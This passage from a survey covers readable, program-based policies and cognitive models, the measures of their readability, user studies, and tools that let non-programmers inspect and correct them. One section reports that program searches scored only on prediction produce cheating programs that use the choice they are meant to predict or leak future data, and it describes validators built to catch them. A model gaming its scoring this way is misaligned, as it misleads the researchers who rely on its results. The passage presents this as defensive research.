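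Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, closed most or all of that gap. On five sets of data from humans, monkeys, rats and flies, their best-fitting programs predicted choices about as well as neural networks on average. Some programs also led to findings that the researchers could check. In the human task, people chose among four options that paid between 1 and 100 points. In standard models, each new reward shifts a person's estimate of an option a little. The discovered programs pointed to a different rule, in which the latest reward replaces the old estimate entirely, while the estimates for the other options drift towards the recent average. If so, a high reward two or more choices ago should make people more likely to switch, and the researchers then found this pattern in the data.

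A search that rewards only prediction will also find ways to cheat. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, describe a system called DisCo that checks every program before scoring it. Its Validator applies four tests:

1. The program must give the same output whenever it receives the same input.
2. It must not use the choice that it is supposed to predict.
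3. Its prediction must stay the same when the Validator scrambles the data from later choices.
4. It must not count backwards from the end of a list. In Python, position −1 means the last item, so a program that looks up "the previous choice" at the very start would read the final one.

Kwon and colleagues measured fit with BIC, which rises with prediction errors and with each adjustable number in the program, so lower is better. On a planning task, programs from the full system scored about 221, and a model written by scientists scored 255. When they removed the Validator and a second component, the Cleaner, the average score fell to 158, but scores varied widely between runs. The lower average is not clear evidence of better programs, because up to 17.8% of the accepted programs gave inconsistent outputs and up to 2.5% used the choice they were predicting. GeCCo, a similar system without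 these checks, ended with an invalid program in two of five runs on each of three tasks.

### When several programs predict equally well

Suppose the resident is at home only in the evenings. "If someone is home and temperature < 19, heat" and "if it is after six and temperature < 19, heat" then fit her log equally well. The log can't identify which rule she follows, and this is the problem of identifiability. Bayes' rule shows why more of the same data won't help. If programs P and Q give the data the same probability, then

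```
probability of P given the data     probability of P beforehand
-------------------------------  =  ---------------------------
probability of Q given the data     probability of Q beforehand
```

Only the prior favours one program over the other. With a language model, the system will therefore tend to return whichever program the model was more likely to write. An example from a day off would distinguish the two rules, because she would be home before six.

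*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) measured how common the problem is among wrong answers to ARC puzzles. In these puzzles, people see a few pairs of coloured grids, work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule was to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. Many people coloured the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third. LeGris and colleagues had a language model make small edits to a correct program and kept the edited programs that reproduced a person's wrong answer exactly. They found at least one such program for 49% of the wrong answers, and the median for those answers was two different programs. For about 2% of the answers they could reproduce, the program also fitted every example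 the person had seen, so the "wrong" rule was arguably as valid as the intended one.

Identifiability can also fail inside a single program. If a rule heats the house when the temperature is below a + b, it behaves the same whether a is 10 and b is 9 or the other way round, so a log cannot be used to tell which is right. DisCo's Cleaner flags such redundancy by looking for numbers that rise and fall together across participants, or that hardly vary from one participant to another. It then prompts the language model to merge or remove them. The simpler program replaces the original if it fits about as well. This makes each remaining number more meaningful, but does not help to choose between two different programs that both fit.

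Two programs may predict the same choices but differ in what they assume the brain keeps track of, such as the value of each option. In *Toward an automated science of the mind*, Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026) suggest recording brain activity to tell such programs apart. Other researchers treat the programs only as hypotheses. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), which compares how people and language models play a repeated game, takes this view and studies the simplest programs that fit well instead of the best-fitting ones.

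A resident may not care which of two equivalent programs heats her house until she edits it. Suppose a language model has written separate rules for weekdays and weekends, each with a threshold of 19. This program behaves exactly like one with a single threshold of 19. But if she changes the first 19 to 20, the house will be warmer only on weekdays.

### Do the programs stay small?

Programs written by language models can grow long when no grammar limits them. Ahmed and colleagues' Pong program has about 20 lines, excluding comments, and their Flappy Bird program has about 60. EvoEngineer's best LunarLander program has 59. Guo and colleagues argue that a longer search makes programs shorter as well as better, citing an 80-line program from the shorter search. But their results table lists 30 to 50 lines for the shorter search, so it is unclear from their figures whether the programs shrank.

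Kasenberg and colleagues measured the effect of asking for simplicity. Their first search selected programs only for prediction accuracy. These programs had 2.7 times as many lines as the models written by scientists, and 12.7 times the Halstead effort, an estimate of reading difficulty based on the number and variety of operations and variables. A second search then simplified the programs while requiring them to keep a set share of their improvement over the scientists' model.

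| Share of improvement to keep | Effort, compared with the best-fitting program | How the researchers found them |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | often not fully understandable |
| 75% | 14% | understandable with moderate effort |
| 50% | 10% | readily understandable |

The simplest programs required about 40% less effort by this measure than the ones scientists had written, and most still predicted better. A search that rewards simplicity can therefore produce small programs, but with some loss of accuracy. The researchers themselves judged readability, and they know terms such as "learning rate" and "perseveration" from their own field.

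This kind of code may be easier to follow than a program in a small language, because many people already know Python and language models usually add descriptive names and comments. But the code and its comments can also mislead. In the Flappy Bird program, three of the tests have no effect, because the bird does the same thing whether or not the condition holds. One of them checks whether the bird's vertical speed is above 3.0, so changing that number to make the bird more careful would make no difference. A comment in the Pong program explains the prediction with an example of 10 time steps, while the code uses 5.

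Programs in a small language can also contain pointless steps, such as the more than twenty right turns in a row in the LEAPS program. But a small language has fewer kinds of instruction for a reader to learn, and a computer can more easily check its programs for useless tests. Line counts don't show which advantage matters more to a reader. Finding out would require a test in which comparable readers work with the same policy in both languages.

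A system can also use a language model and still write its programs in a small language. LeGris and colleagues gave a model the full specification of a language made for ARC puzzles and had it edit programs in that language. Their method reproduced about twice as many human errors as a search through all 16 million possible one-line changes. Liu and colleagues had a model write ordinary code, translated it into the small language used for Karel, and improved the result by hill climbing.

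## What makes a program readable, and to whom?

Researchers who test whether people can read a policy usually test simulatability, which is how well a person can work out by hand what the policy will do. This is convenient because every question has a right answer. The researcher describes a situation, asks what the policy will do, and compares the reply with the program's actual behaviour. Kohler and colleagues distinguish two versions of simulatability, which they take from the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton. One is how hard it is to work out the action for a single state, and the other is how hard it is to read through the whole policy.

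A person can simulate a program without understanding why it works. Suppose the resident's heating starts below 18.5 degrees and stops at 19.5. She may correctly predict what it will do at any temperature without knowing why there are two thresholds. If she then simplifies the rule by setting both to 19, the boiler will go back to switching on and off all evening.

She can also simulate a rule correctly without noticing that it is wrong. The rule "If someone is home and temperature < 19, heat" leaves the heating off in an empty house at −5 degrees. She could work that out if asked and still not think about the pipes freezing. To find the fault, she has to think of the empty house in January and compare what the rule does there with what she wants.

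### Length, nesting and names

A program's length matters more for some questions than for others. To find every situation in which the paddle moves up, a reader has to go through all 384 tests in VIPER's Pong tree, but working out one action takes only eight or nine if the tree is evenly balanced. Kohler and colleagues cite user studies in which people found decision trees easier to understand than models made of equations, and in which a model's size affected how readable people found it. The studies' titles suggest they dealt with classification, such as predicting what a protein does, rather than with policies.

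Nesting makes it harder to see which instruction takes priority. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) gives an example from MicroRTS, a strategy game in which players collect resources and train units to fight. The program loops over the player's units and gives each one a command, which later lines can't overwrite. In one version, the command to train workers is in a loop inside the main loop, so the program tries it on every unit before doing anything else. In another, the command is directly in the main loop, so the program could spend the resources on something else first.

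These two versions behaved identically in the tests, though a reader might reasonably expect them to play differently. The program trains its workers at the start of the game, when the player can't yet afford a barracks, and without a barracks there are no other fighters to spend resources on. To tell whether the nesting matters, then, a reader needs to know the game's prices as well as the programming language.

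Names have little effect on simulatability in the narrow sense. The heating rule could also look like this:

```
if x1 = 1 and x2 < 19: a1
otherwise: a0
```

Anyone given values for x1 and x2 can work out the action as easily as before. But nobody could tell that the rule doesn't account for the pipes, because nothing in it refers to a house.

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) illustrates this difference with decision trees distilled from neural networks for several games, including LunarLander and Ms. Pac-Man. The LunarLander tree tests physical quantities. On one path, the vertical velocity is below −0.1 and the craft is hardly turning, so the tree fires the main engine, which makes sense because it slows the fall. The Ms. Pac-Man tree tests 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen. On one path, feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at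 most 20.08, so the tree chooses action 7. Both paths are about equally easy to follow, but only the first lets a reader judge whether the action is sensible.

Qian and colleagues also ran a study with 50 people, using the Ms. Pac-Man tree. Participants answered four questions about which action the tree would choose, then rated how much they trusted it. The study didn't compare the tree with another format, and the results appear only as charts. The published questions don't seem to fit the published tree. They give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, whereas the tree starts by testing feature 13 and the thresholds on the path above are all below 21. The published tree also shows only the top three levels, while the game scores come from the full tree, so even perfect answers would show only that people can follow a short flowchart.

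A familiar name helps only if the primitive behind it does what the name suggests. Suppose "someone is home" means "the sensor in the hall has detected movement in the last half hour". A heating rule that uses this primitive looks correct, but the heating goes off whenever the resident sits and reads for an hour. She won't find the cause in the text of the program, because the fault is in the primitive. A more accurate name, such as "recent movement in the hall", would be less natural but more helpful to her here.

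### A rule with weighted conditions

A program can use concepts that its readers know and still be hard to follow. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, describe a system that learns programs for job shop scheduling. In this problem, a factory has a set of jobs, each made up of operations that need particular machines, and wants to finish them all as early as possible. The program repeatedly chooses one of five rules of thumb that factories already use, such as "take the job with the most work remaining". This is one of the programs it found:

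```
if 1.00 + 0.79 × LD − 0.84 × AM + 1.20 × AO − 0.84 × JD − 1.84 × ST > 0:
    take the job with the most work remaining
else if −1.11 − 0.24 × LD + 1.66 × AM + 1.35 × AO − 1.98 × JD + 1.46 × ST > 0:
    take the job with the fewest operations remaining
otherwise:
    take the job with the shortest next operation
```

The five features range from 0 to 1:

| Feature | What it measures |
|---|---|
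| LD | difference between the most and least loaded machines, as a share of the largest load |
| AM | share of machines that are free |
| AO | share of operations that are ready to start |
| JD | difference between the longest and shortest remaining jobs, as a share of the longest |
| ST | difference between the longest and shortest operations, as a share of the longest |

A factory planner would recognise all three actions, but the conditions are difficult. Suppose LD, AM and JD are 0.5, AO is 0.1 and ST is 0.6. The first sum is then −0.43 and the second is −0.38, so the program takes the job with the shortest next operation. Anyone with a calculator can do the ten multiplications involved, so the program is simulatable in the narrow sense.

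It is much harder to say in general when the program will make each choice. With the other four values as above, the program gives priority to the job with the most work remaining whenever ST is below 0.37. If 80% of the machines are free instead of 50%, this threshold falls to 0.23. The threshold for each feature depends on the other four, so the planner can't use a single number to predict when the program will switch. As in the single-neuron heating controller, changing one number moves several thresholds.

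The names don't help much either. Hu and colleagues call LD "machine load balance", but it is 0 when the loads are equal and rises as they become less equal. The same is true of JD and ST. A planner who relied on the names would read three of the five weights backwards.

Hu and colleagues explain the first condition from the signs of its weights. The program tends to avoid the job with the most work remaining when operation times vary a lot, and they suggest this is because long operations would hold up the others. The tendency follows from the weight of −1.84, but the suggested reason is a plausible guess about why the search ended up with that weight, and the program contains no evidence for it.

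The weights produce better schedules than single rules of thumb. On a standard set of problems with 100 jobs and 20 machines, the learned programs' schedules were on average 1.02% longer than the best known, compared with 7.74% for the best single rule for each problem. But the system was trained separately on each problem, so a planner used to one set of weights would face new ones in the next program. Hu and colleagues limit programs to a depth of four because large ones are hard to understand, but a program of that depth can still have 15 conditions containing 90 numbers in total. They describe their programs as human-readable and editable, but leave tests with people to future work.

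### Measuring readability without readers

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have looked for measures that a computer can calculate. Kohler and colleagues use one for each version of simulatability. They estimate how hard it is to work out a single action from the time a processor takes to compute it, and how hard it is to read the whole policy from its size in bytes. They first rewrite every policy as plain Python that performs one operation at a time. Otherwise, a neural network can look simple because one short command performs thousands of multiplications, and large and small policies of the same kind get nearly the same score.

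One study produced about 40,000 policies, including weighted sums, decision trees and small neural networks. Judged by time, trees were more readable than networks. Judged by size, a network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters. No kind of policy offered the best compromise between readability and reward on every task. A small network did best on LunarLander and a tree on Pong.

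This evaluation had no human participants. Kohler and colleagues checked that their measures agreed with the conclusions of earlier user studies, for example that trees are easier to understand than equations. They also found that networks with worse scores took longer to verify formally. That is good evidence that the measures track how complicated a policy is for a computer, but people and computers find different things difficult. A processor multiplies by −30.830 about as easily as it compares two numbers, while most people would find the multiplication much harder. The size measure also penalises descriptive names. In the Python version of the MountainCar policy, the car's position appears as `s[0]`. Replacing this with "position" would help a reader, but it would make the file larger, so the policy would count as less readable.

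Bashir and colleagues take a different approach, which they call the LINT score. They ask whether a description of a program in ordinary language contains enough information to rebuild it:

1. A language model receives the program and an explanation of its programming language. It has to describe what the program does without going through it line by line or using programming jargon.
2. A second copy of the model checks the description for jargon. If it finds any, the first copy has to write a new one.
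3. A third copy receives only the description and the explanation of the language, and tries to write the program again. It gets five attempts, and the best one counts.
4. A computer compares the behaviour of the rebuilt program with that of the original.

The score is the average similarity over a set of programs:

```
LINT = average of similarity(program, program rebuilt from its description)
```

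Bashir and colleagues tested the score with GPT-4, on programs that somebody had deliberately made hard to read. They began with ten small tasks in the language C, such as sorting a list. The model rebuilt all ten ordinary programs correctly and none of the ten obscure versions, which had won prizes in a contest for unreadable code. Next they took policies for MicroRTS and added lines that had no effect on how the policy played. The table shows how often the rebuilt policy chose the same action as the original:

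| Policies | Unchanged | Some useless lines | More useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 written by a search program | 94.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| 10 written by people | 98% | 92% | 85% |

The agreement falls as the programs become more cluttered, as it should, and is 73.2% for those with the most useless lines. But if you compare each of the 20 policies with another picked at random from the same set, they agree on 73.3% of actions, because so many moves in the game consist of workers collecting resources. So with the most useless lines, the description led to a program no closer to the original than a random one from the set.

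This evaluation had no human readers either. Its assumption that people find cluttered programs harder to read and programs by human authors easier is reasonable, but it leaves open how the score would rank two ordinary programs. Bashir and colleagues say that user studies should remain the gold standard. They also warn that the model may draw on more knowledge of strategy games than a beginner has. They advise against using the score as a search target, because the system could learn to produce descriptions that only another model can use. The score also depends on which model calculates it. A newer model might well rebuild the prize-winning obscure programs, which would raise their scores without making them easier for people to read.

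### Four descriptions of one driving policy

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, tested people on the same policy in different formats. They recruited 231 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and only 46 reported any computing experience.

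The policy steers a simulated car along a three-lane highway. It is a decision tree with seven tests and eight final actions. A person had written it for an earlier project, so it was not a learned policy, although it has the form that a learned one could take. Each participant saw it in one of four formats:

- a diagram of the tree
- a program made of *if* and *else* statements
- a text that a template generated from the tree
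- a simplified text, with plainer wording and indented lines

All four versions of the description contained the same information. Participants first watched a one-minute video of the car, which ended in a crash for some and at a finish line for others. They then watched four eight-second clips. After each one, they chose what the car would do next from five options, such as moving right and speeding up, and rated how confident they were. Then they received the description and answered the same four questions again. Finally, they filled in a questionnaire about how useful, easy and trustworthy they found the description.

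The main score measures how much the description improved their predictions:

```
score = sum of (confidence × result) with the description
      − sum of (confidence × result) without it
```

The result is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and confidence runs from 0.2 to 1. Someone who first answers wrongly with moderate confidence (0.6), then correctly with high confidence (0.8), gains 0.8 − (−0.6) = 1.4 points on that question. Over four questions, the score can range from −8 to 8.

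Participants made the best predictions with the tree. Tambwekar and Gombolay estimate that participants with the tree got 1.26 more of the four questions right than those with the simplified text, and 1.14 more than those with the template text. On the main score, the tree was 2.52 points ahead of the simplified text, and the program was 1.41 points ahead of it. Tambwekar and Gombolay do not report a significant difference between the tree and the program.

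In the questionnaire, however, participants rated the simplified text as more useful than either the tree or the program, and they found the program harder to use than the other three formats. One called the program "functionally useless" for the task. A developer who chose the format people said they liked would therefore have chosen one that led to worse predictions. Trust did not differ significantly between formats. Participants who had seen the car crash viewed the system less favourably, but their predictions were no worse.

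The result for people with little computing experience is the most relevant to non-programmers, but it is harder to interpret. *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, reports that these participants had better prediction scores with the simplified text than with the tree or the program. The 2024 version gives the same estimates but describes them as improvements in "relative" scores.

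The estimates describe an interaction, which is how much the gap between two formats changes with experience. Suppose experienced people score three points higher with a tree than with text, and inexperienced people score one point higher. Text then does two points better relative to the tree among inexperienced people, but both groups still do better with the tree.

In the published results, the tree led the simplified text by 2.52 points, and low experience reduced that lead by 2.16. In such models, the first number often describes experienced participants and the second shows how the others differ from them. If Tambwekar and Gombolay set up their model this way, inexperienced participants scored about 0.36 points higher with the tree than with the simplified text, which is close to no difference. They would have scored about the same with the program as with the simplified text (1.41 −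 1.44). The tree's large lead would then come mostly from the 46 people with computing experience, or about a dozen per format.

This calculation depends on the model's setup, and neither version reports inexperienced participants' average scores for each format. So the experiment does not establish that people with little computing experience predict better from text. It does suggest they gain less from a tree than experienced people do, and that the overall result in favour of trees may not apply to them.

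Participants rated their own experience, a crude measure that Tambwekar and Gombolay would like to replace with a short quiz. The study also used only one policy, with seven tests. A text version of a policy with 50 tests would fill several pages, and the result of the comparison might be different.

### Noticing that a rule is wrong

Someone who wants to correct a policy has to notice that something is wrong with it, and being able to predict what it will do doesn't guarantee this. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested both abilities in experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model, which was a weighted sum of either two or eight facts about the apartment. Some saw the weights, and others saw only the model's prediction.

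People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at predicting its output. But seeing the weights made participants worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes on unusual apartments. The researchers think the extra information probably overloaded them. Someone focused on the formula may pay less attention to what is odd about the apartment.

The experiments tested price estimates rather than policies, and a weighted sum is harder to understand than the resident's heating rule. Still, they show that people who can simulate a model do not always catch its errors.

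In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can check formal rules for an autonomous system. The rules were in signal temporal logic, a notation for how measurements may change over time. A household example would be "whenever someone is home, the temperature must reach 19 degrees within 30 minutes". Such a rule only limits what the system may do and doesn't choose an action, so a reader has to imagine all the behaviour that the rules allow.

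In one study, 62 participants, some of whom already knew formal methods, judged whether sets of rules for a player in a simple game of capture the flag would keep the player safe and let it complete its task. They were right 45% of the time on average, which is no better than guessing. They tended to approve the rules, so they did better on sound sets than on faulty ones. They were about as confident when wrong as when right, and those who knew formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence.

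A short program should be easier to check, because it specifies one action for each situation. But the tendency to approve could affect any review in which a person reads a rule and judges whether it is correct. If the heating controller shows the resident its rule with the question "Is this right?", her "yes" may mean only that she saw nothing wrong. The controller could instead show her a question about what should happen in an empty house at −5 degrees. She can answer that without reading the rule, and the controller can compare her answer with what the program would do.

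## How can someone inspect and correct a program without reading code?

When a resident wakes up to a cold house, she knows the heating program did something wrong, but not which part is at fault. To correct it without reading code, she needs another view of the program and a way to change the program through that view. Every view leaves something out, so the view she gets affects which faults she can find.

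### Four ways to show the same program

Suppose the heating program now protects the pipes:

```
if temperature < 5: heat
else if someone is home and temperature < 19: heat
otherwise: do not heat
```

A flow diagram of this program has three questions and four endings. The resident can follow the arrows and see every case, including a frost that hasn't happened yet. But diagrams get crowded quickly. A state machine with two modes has at most two arrows between them, while one with ten modes can have 90. Tian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SQLucid*, decided against diagrams for their database tool because earlier research had found that they can become too complex for non-experts. The tree diagram that did well in Tambwekar and Gombolay's driving study had only seven tests.

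Blocks are pieces of program that snap together on the screen, with menus or boxes for the parts that can change. Rousillon, a tool for collecting data from websites, shows its programs as blocks in a language called Helena. Chasins's *Helena Scraper and Automator* explains that the user demonstrates how to collect the first row of data and the tool writes a program for the rest. Blocks show the whole program and prevent typing errors, and the menus show the alternatives. However, the user still has to understand loops and the order of the rules, so reading blocks is not very different from reading code.

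Numbered steps in plain language work best when a program does one thing after another. They are less suitable for programs with many branches, because an "otherwise" can end up far from its "if". A short step can also hide a complicated operation. For example, "Merge the two tables" is easy to read but leaves out how the computer decides which rows belong together.

A replay shows the readings at each moment of a recorded run and what the program did. It would quickly reveal a boiler that switches on and off all evening, which is hard to spot in a diagram. But it shows only the branches that ran. If the house stayed above 15 degrees all week, the resident could watch the whole replay without learning that the frost rule exists.

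### Editing one step of a database query

SQLucid combines numbered steps with a kind of replay. It is for people who want to query a database without learning SQL, the usual language for this. A language model turns the user's question into an SQL query, which the system displays as steps in English.

In an example from the paper, a social scientist wants to know which airport had the most flights to the most popular destination in the first quarter of 2022. The system produces two lists of five steps, one to find the destination and one to find the airport. One step keeps only the records from January, and none includes the year. She changes "January" to "between January and March", adds a step for 2022 and presses a button. A second model then turns the edited text into SQL and merges it into the existing query.

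The system also helps her check the steps against the data. If she points at a column name, the system finds and highlights that column. If she clicks on a step, it runs the query up to that point and shows the result. For a question about the cheapest flight from Los Angeles to Honolulu, the first step shows all flights, the second shows only those on that route, and the third shows the lowest price.

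Tian and colleagues compared SQLucid with two other tools. MISP gives users multiple-choice questions about parts of the query that the model predicted with low confidence. DIY lets users change names and values with drop-down menus. Thirty university students, half of whom had never used SQL, used all three tools, with ten minutes and eight tasks for each.

| Tool | Tasks finished | Share of these that were right | Right answers, new to SQL | Right answers, SQL experts |
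|---|---|---|---|---|
| MISP | 3.0 | 56% | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| DIY | 5.4 | 67% | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| SQLucid | 6.6 | 85% | 5.4 | 5.9 |

The students who were new to SQL did almost as well with SQLucid as the experts did. This is good evidence that people can correct a program in a language they don't know, but weaker evidence about people who can't code at all, since a student who is new to SQL may still know another programming language. Participants rated their confidence in SQLucid's queries at 6.4 out of 7, although about one in seven of their finished answers was wrong.

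A smaller study with eight people tested the effect of adding highlighting and intermediate results to the editable steps. Participants finished 4.9 tasks and got 82% of them right with the editable steps alone, compared with 6.4 tasks and 84% with the added features. These features therefore seem to save time more than they prevent mistakes, though eight people are too few to be sure.

Some mistakes remain even when the steps describe the query correctly. The paper's first author tried 100 tasks and failed on 11, five of them because of misunderstandings. In one, the query looked for people whose citizenship was "French", but the database lists it as "France".

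### Adding examples

A user can also correct a program by giving the system more examples of what she wants. *WebRobot* (2022) describes a tool that works this way to collect data from websites. In its main example, Ellie wants the address and phone number of every store near each zip code on a list. After she copies the details of two stores, the tool produces a program that loops over the stores on the page. When she goes on to the second page, it produces a program with two loops, one after the other. Once she starts on the second zip code, it produces a program with three nested loops. Unlike Helena, the tool doesn't ask her to edit a program that is wrong.

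Ellie has to notice when the results are wrong, though she never has to look at a program. Tian and colleagues rejected this form of correction for databases because a user might have to search through many rows to find the wrong ones. They also thought a new query might fit the marked rows without being the one the user wanted.

### Repair by the smallest change

When a program runs over time, a user can correct it by marking a specific moment in a replay. *SMT-based Robot Transition Repair* (Holtz, Guha and Biswas, 2020) applies this to robots controlled by state machines. Its main example is a soccer robot that goes to the ball and should then kick it, but sometimes just stands there. A person watches the replay, picks the moment when the robot should have kicked, and selects "Kick" from a menu. The system then works out which numbers in the program have to change.

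In the worked example, the robot may kick only if four conditions hold. The system fills in the readings from the marked moment:

```
aim error:          π/60 < π/50          true
distance to ball:   50 < limit           true, since the limit is 80
sideways distance:  40 < 0.5 × limit     false, since 0.5 × 80 = 40
waiting time:       5 > 2 + 2            true
```

Only the third condition fails, and by a small margin. Any limit above 80 would satisfy it, and the paper's repair raises the limit to 80.5. The person who marked the mistake doesn't need to know that the program contains a distance limit.

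With several corrections, there may be no set of numbers that satisfies them all. The system therefore looks for the changes that minimise

```
H × (number of corrections not met) + |change 1| + |change 2| + ...
```

H is the penalty for ignoring a correction. Suppose the resident's threshold is 19 degrees and she marks a moment when she was home at 19.3 degrees and wanted heating. Meeting this correction requires raising the threshold by slightly more than 0.3. The system makes the change if H is 1, but ignores her correction if H is 0.2, because the penalty is then smaller than the change. Holtz and colleagues can also have the solver first meet as many corrections as possible and only then keep the changes small.

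Small changes are preferable because a few corrections leave most of the program's behaviour unspecified, and staying close to the old numbers should preserve whatever nobody complained about. This is only a rule of thumb, since a tiny change to a threshold can have a large effect, for instance when the thermometer reads whole degrees. The sum also mixes units, so moving a threshold by one degree counts as much as moving bedtime by one hour, unless someone rescales them.

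Holtz and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots, each in thousands of situations. For comparison, an expert with full access to the code had 30 minutes to adjust the same numbers by hand.

| Task | Corrections | Success before | After the expert | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring a goal | 2 | 42% | 44% | 89% |
| Deflecting a pass | 3 | 1% | 65% | 80% |
| Docking with a charger | 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
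| Overtaking slower cars | 2 | 50% | 71% | 86% |

In a separate test, a search through all combinations of six numbers also reached 89% on the scoring task, but it took 1,300 hours of computing time, compared with a hundredth of a second for the repair.

The method also worked on a real soccer robot. With numbers tuned in simulation, the robot scored in about a quarter of 90 attempts. Three corrections raised this to 73%, and two more raised it to about 85%. A more complicated program that the team had tuned for the RoboCup 2017 competition scored in about 75%, although it was built to handle special cases that this test left out.

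However, the smallest change may not fix the problem. In one test, the robot kicked too early, and a single "don't kick yet" correction raised its success rate only from 78.5% to 78.6%, because the robot waited for one time step, a fraction of a second, and then kicked anyway. Holtz and colleagues therefore let the user continue the run in simulation and mark when the robot should kick. The system turned this into 26 instructions not to kick and one to kick. That fixed the marked case but made the robot worse in others, and the overall success rate was 78.3%. Adding 20 recorded kicks that had been right raised it to 82.6%, so it helps to mark good behaviour as well as mistakes.

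This kind of repair changes only the numbers in a program. If the resident wants the heating off after eleven and no rule mentions the time, changing a threshold won't achieve that. Holtz and colleagues designed the method for roboticists. A resident seems well able to mark the moment when a house was too cold, but the experiments didn't include people like her.

### Describing the mistake in words

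A language model can change a program's structure as well as its numbers. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes ARCHITECT, which writes programs for a robot arm. After a failure, a person tells it what went wrong, for example that the robot should have grasped the cup from the top. The model uses this comment and a record of the run to rewrite the program, and saves the advice as a "skill" for later tasks.

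On eight tasks, including folding a cloth and closing a drawer, the programs succeeded in 65 of 80 attempts after a human expert gave up to five corrections per task. When another model wrote the corrections, the programs succeeded in 30 of 80. Most of the difference came from tasks such as retrieving a banana from under a cloth, where the model's corrections led to no successes.

In a separate study, six people corrected the robot as it stood a cup upright on a table and then a box upright on a shelf. With the skills saved from their own first session, they averaged 0.83 corrections per trial on the second task, compared with 4.67 without them. Three of the six needed none. This is a large reduction, but in a very small sample.

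ARCHITECT has no rule that keeps changes as small as possible. The model generates the program again with the new advice, so it may also change parts that worked. The solver in Holtz and colleagues' system doesn't rewrite the program this way, but that also means it can't add a step to pull the cloth aside first.

### When users don't know what to ask for

A resident correcting a program in words may know exactly what she wants but not how to phrase it so that the system can carry it out. *What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) calls this the abstraction gap. Her request has to use words that the system interprets correctly and include the right amount of detail. "Don't let the bedroom get chilly" would be clear to another person, but a heating program needs a specific sensor and a minimum temperature.

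Li, Radensky and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Task and Concept Learning from Natural Language Instructions and GUI Demonstrations*, studied how people phrase such requests before building a system for them. They showed 58 people pictures of tasks and asked how they would explain each one to a phone assistant. A third of those who saw only the pictures used vague conditions, such as "if it is daytime". Among those who also saw a screenshot of an app with the relevant information, 9% did. People also tended to leave out what should happen when the condition was false. Of 39 descriptions, 18% lacked such an instruction where one was needed, and 33% left out one that a human listener would have inferred.

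Their system, PUMICE, asks the user to explain vague words. Suppose a user tells it to order an iced cappuccino if it's hot. PUMICE recognises a condition and an action, but has no definition for either yet. It first asks how to tell whether it's hot, and she answers that the temperature has to be above 85 degrees Fahrenheit. It then asks where to find the temperature. She opens the weather app and points to the reading, while PUMICE highlights everything on the screen that could be a temperature.

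Next, she demonstrates how to order the drink in the Starbucks app. PUMICE reads the app's menus during the demonstration, so it can order other drinks. Finally, PUMICE asks what to do when the weather isn't hot. She says "order a hot latte" and doesn't have to demonstrate again. If she later uses "hot" about an oven, PUMICE asks whether the word means the same thing there.

SUGILITE, the system underneath PUMICE, records and replays the demonstrations. A tap can be ambiguous, because someone who taps the first hotel in a list may want the cheapest one, the nearest one or just the first. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration in GUI-Based Interactive Task Learning Agents* (2020) describes how SUGILITE asks the user why she chose that item. The system then marks its interpretation of her answer on the app's own screen, where she can check it without seeing a program.

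Li and colleagues tested PUMICE with ten people, who each taught it four tasks, such as setting an earlier alarm when traffic was heavy. All of them succeeded, taking 19 to 25 minutes in total. The six people classed as non-programmers took about a minute longer on average than the four programmers, but the difference was not significant. Most problems came from speech recognition, and participants corrected them by saying "undo" and trying again.

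These results are encouraging, but five of the six non-programmers had used tools such as Excel functions or macros. The study had no comparison system, and participants kept trying until the task worked. They also taught new tasks rather than finding faults in existing ones. PUMICE's conditions could contain only one comparison, so users could not express a condition such as "if someone is home and the temperature is below 19".

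Liu and colleagues took a different approach, grounded abstraction matching, in which the system turns a request into code and then translates the code back into a request that the user can edit. In their example, a journalist has a table of astronauts and asks for the average length of their missions. The system divides each astronaut's hours in space by the number of times "STS" appears in the list of missions. STS was the label for Space Shuttle flights, so anyone who flew only on other spacecraft gets an empty cell. The journalist never sees the code, but she sees a translated step that mentions counting "STS" and changes it to count the commas in the list and add one.

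Twenty-four people each solved the same three spreadsheet problems. Half of the people had these translations. The other half had the same boxes for editing steps but received only general advice, such as to break the task into parts. The group with translations took 33 minutes on average and the other group took 28, but the difference was not significant. The groups also did not differ significantly in the number of attempts or in how usable they found the system.

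The two groups did differ in how they reacted to mistakes. People with translations moved on to the next step 19 times, compared with 7 times in the other group, often because they could see that an answer was partly right. One participant noticed from the steps that the program had looked up the city that hosted the Super Bowl instead of the team that won it. The translations seem to help people understand what a program did, but this experiment doesn't show that they help people correct it faster or more often. The problems may have been too easy to show a difference in success. Also, 14 of the 24 participants were moderately or highly experienced programmers, and only three had little or no experience.

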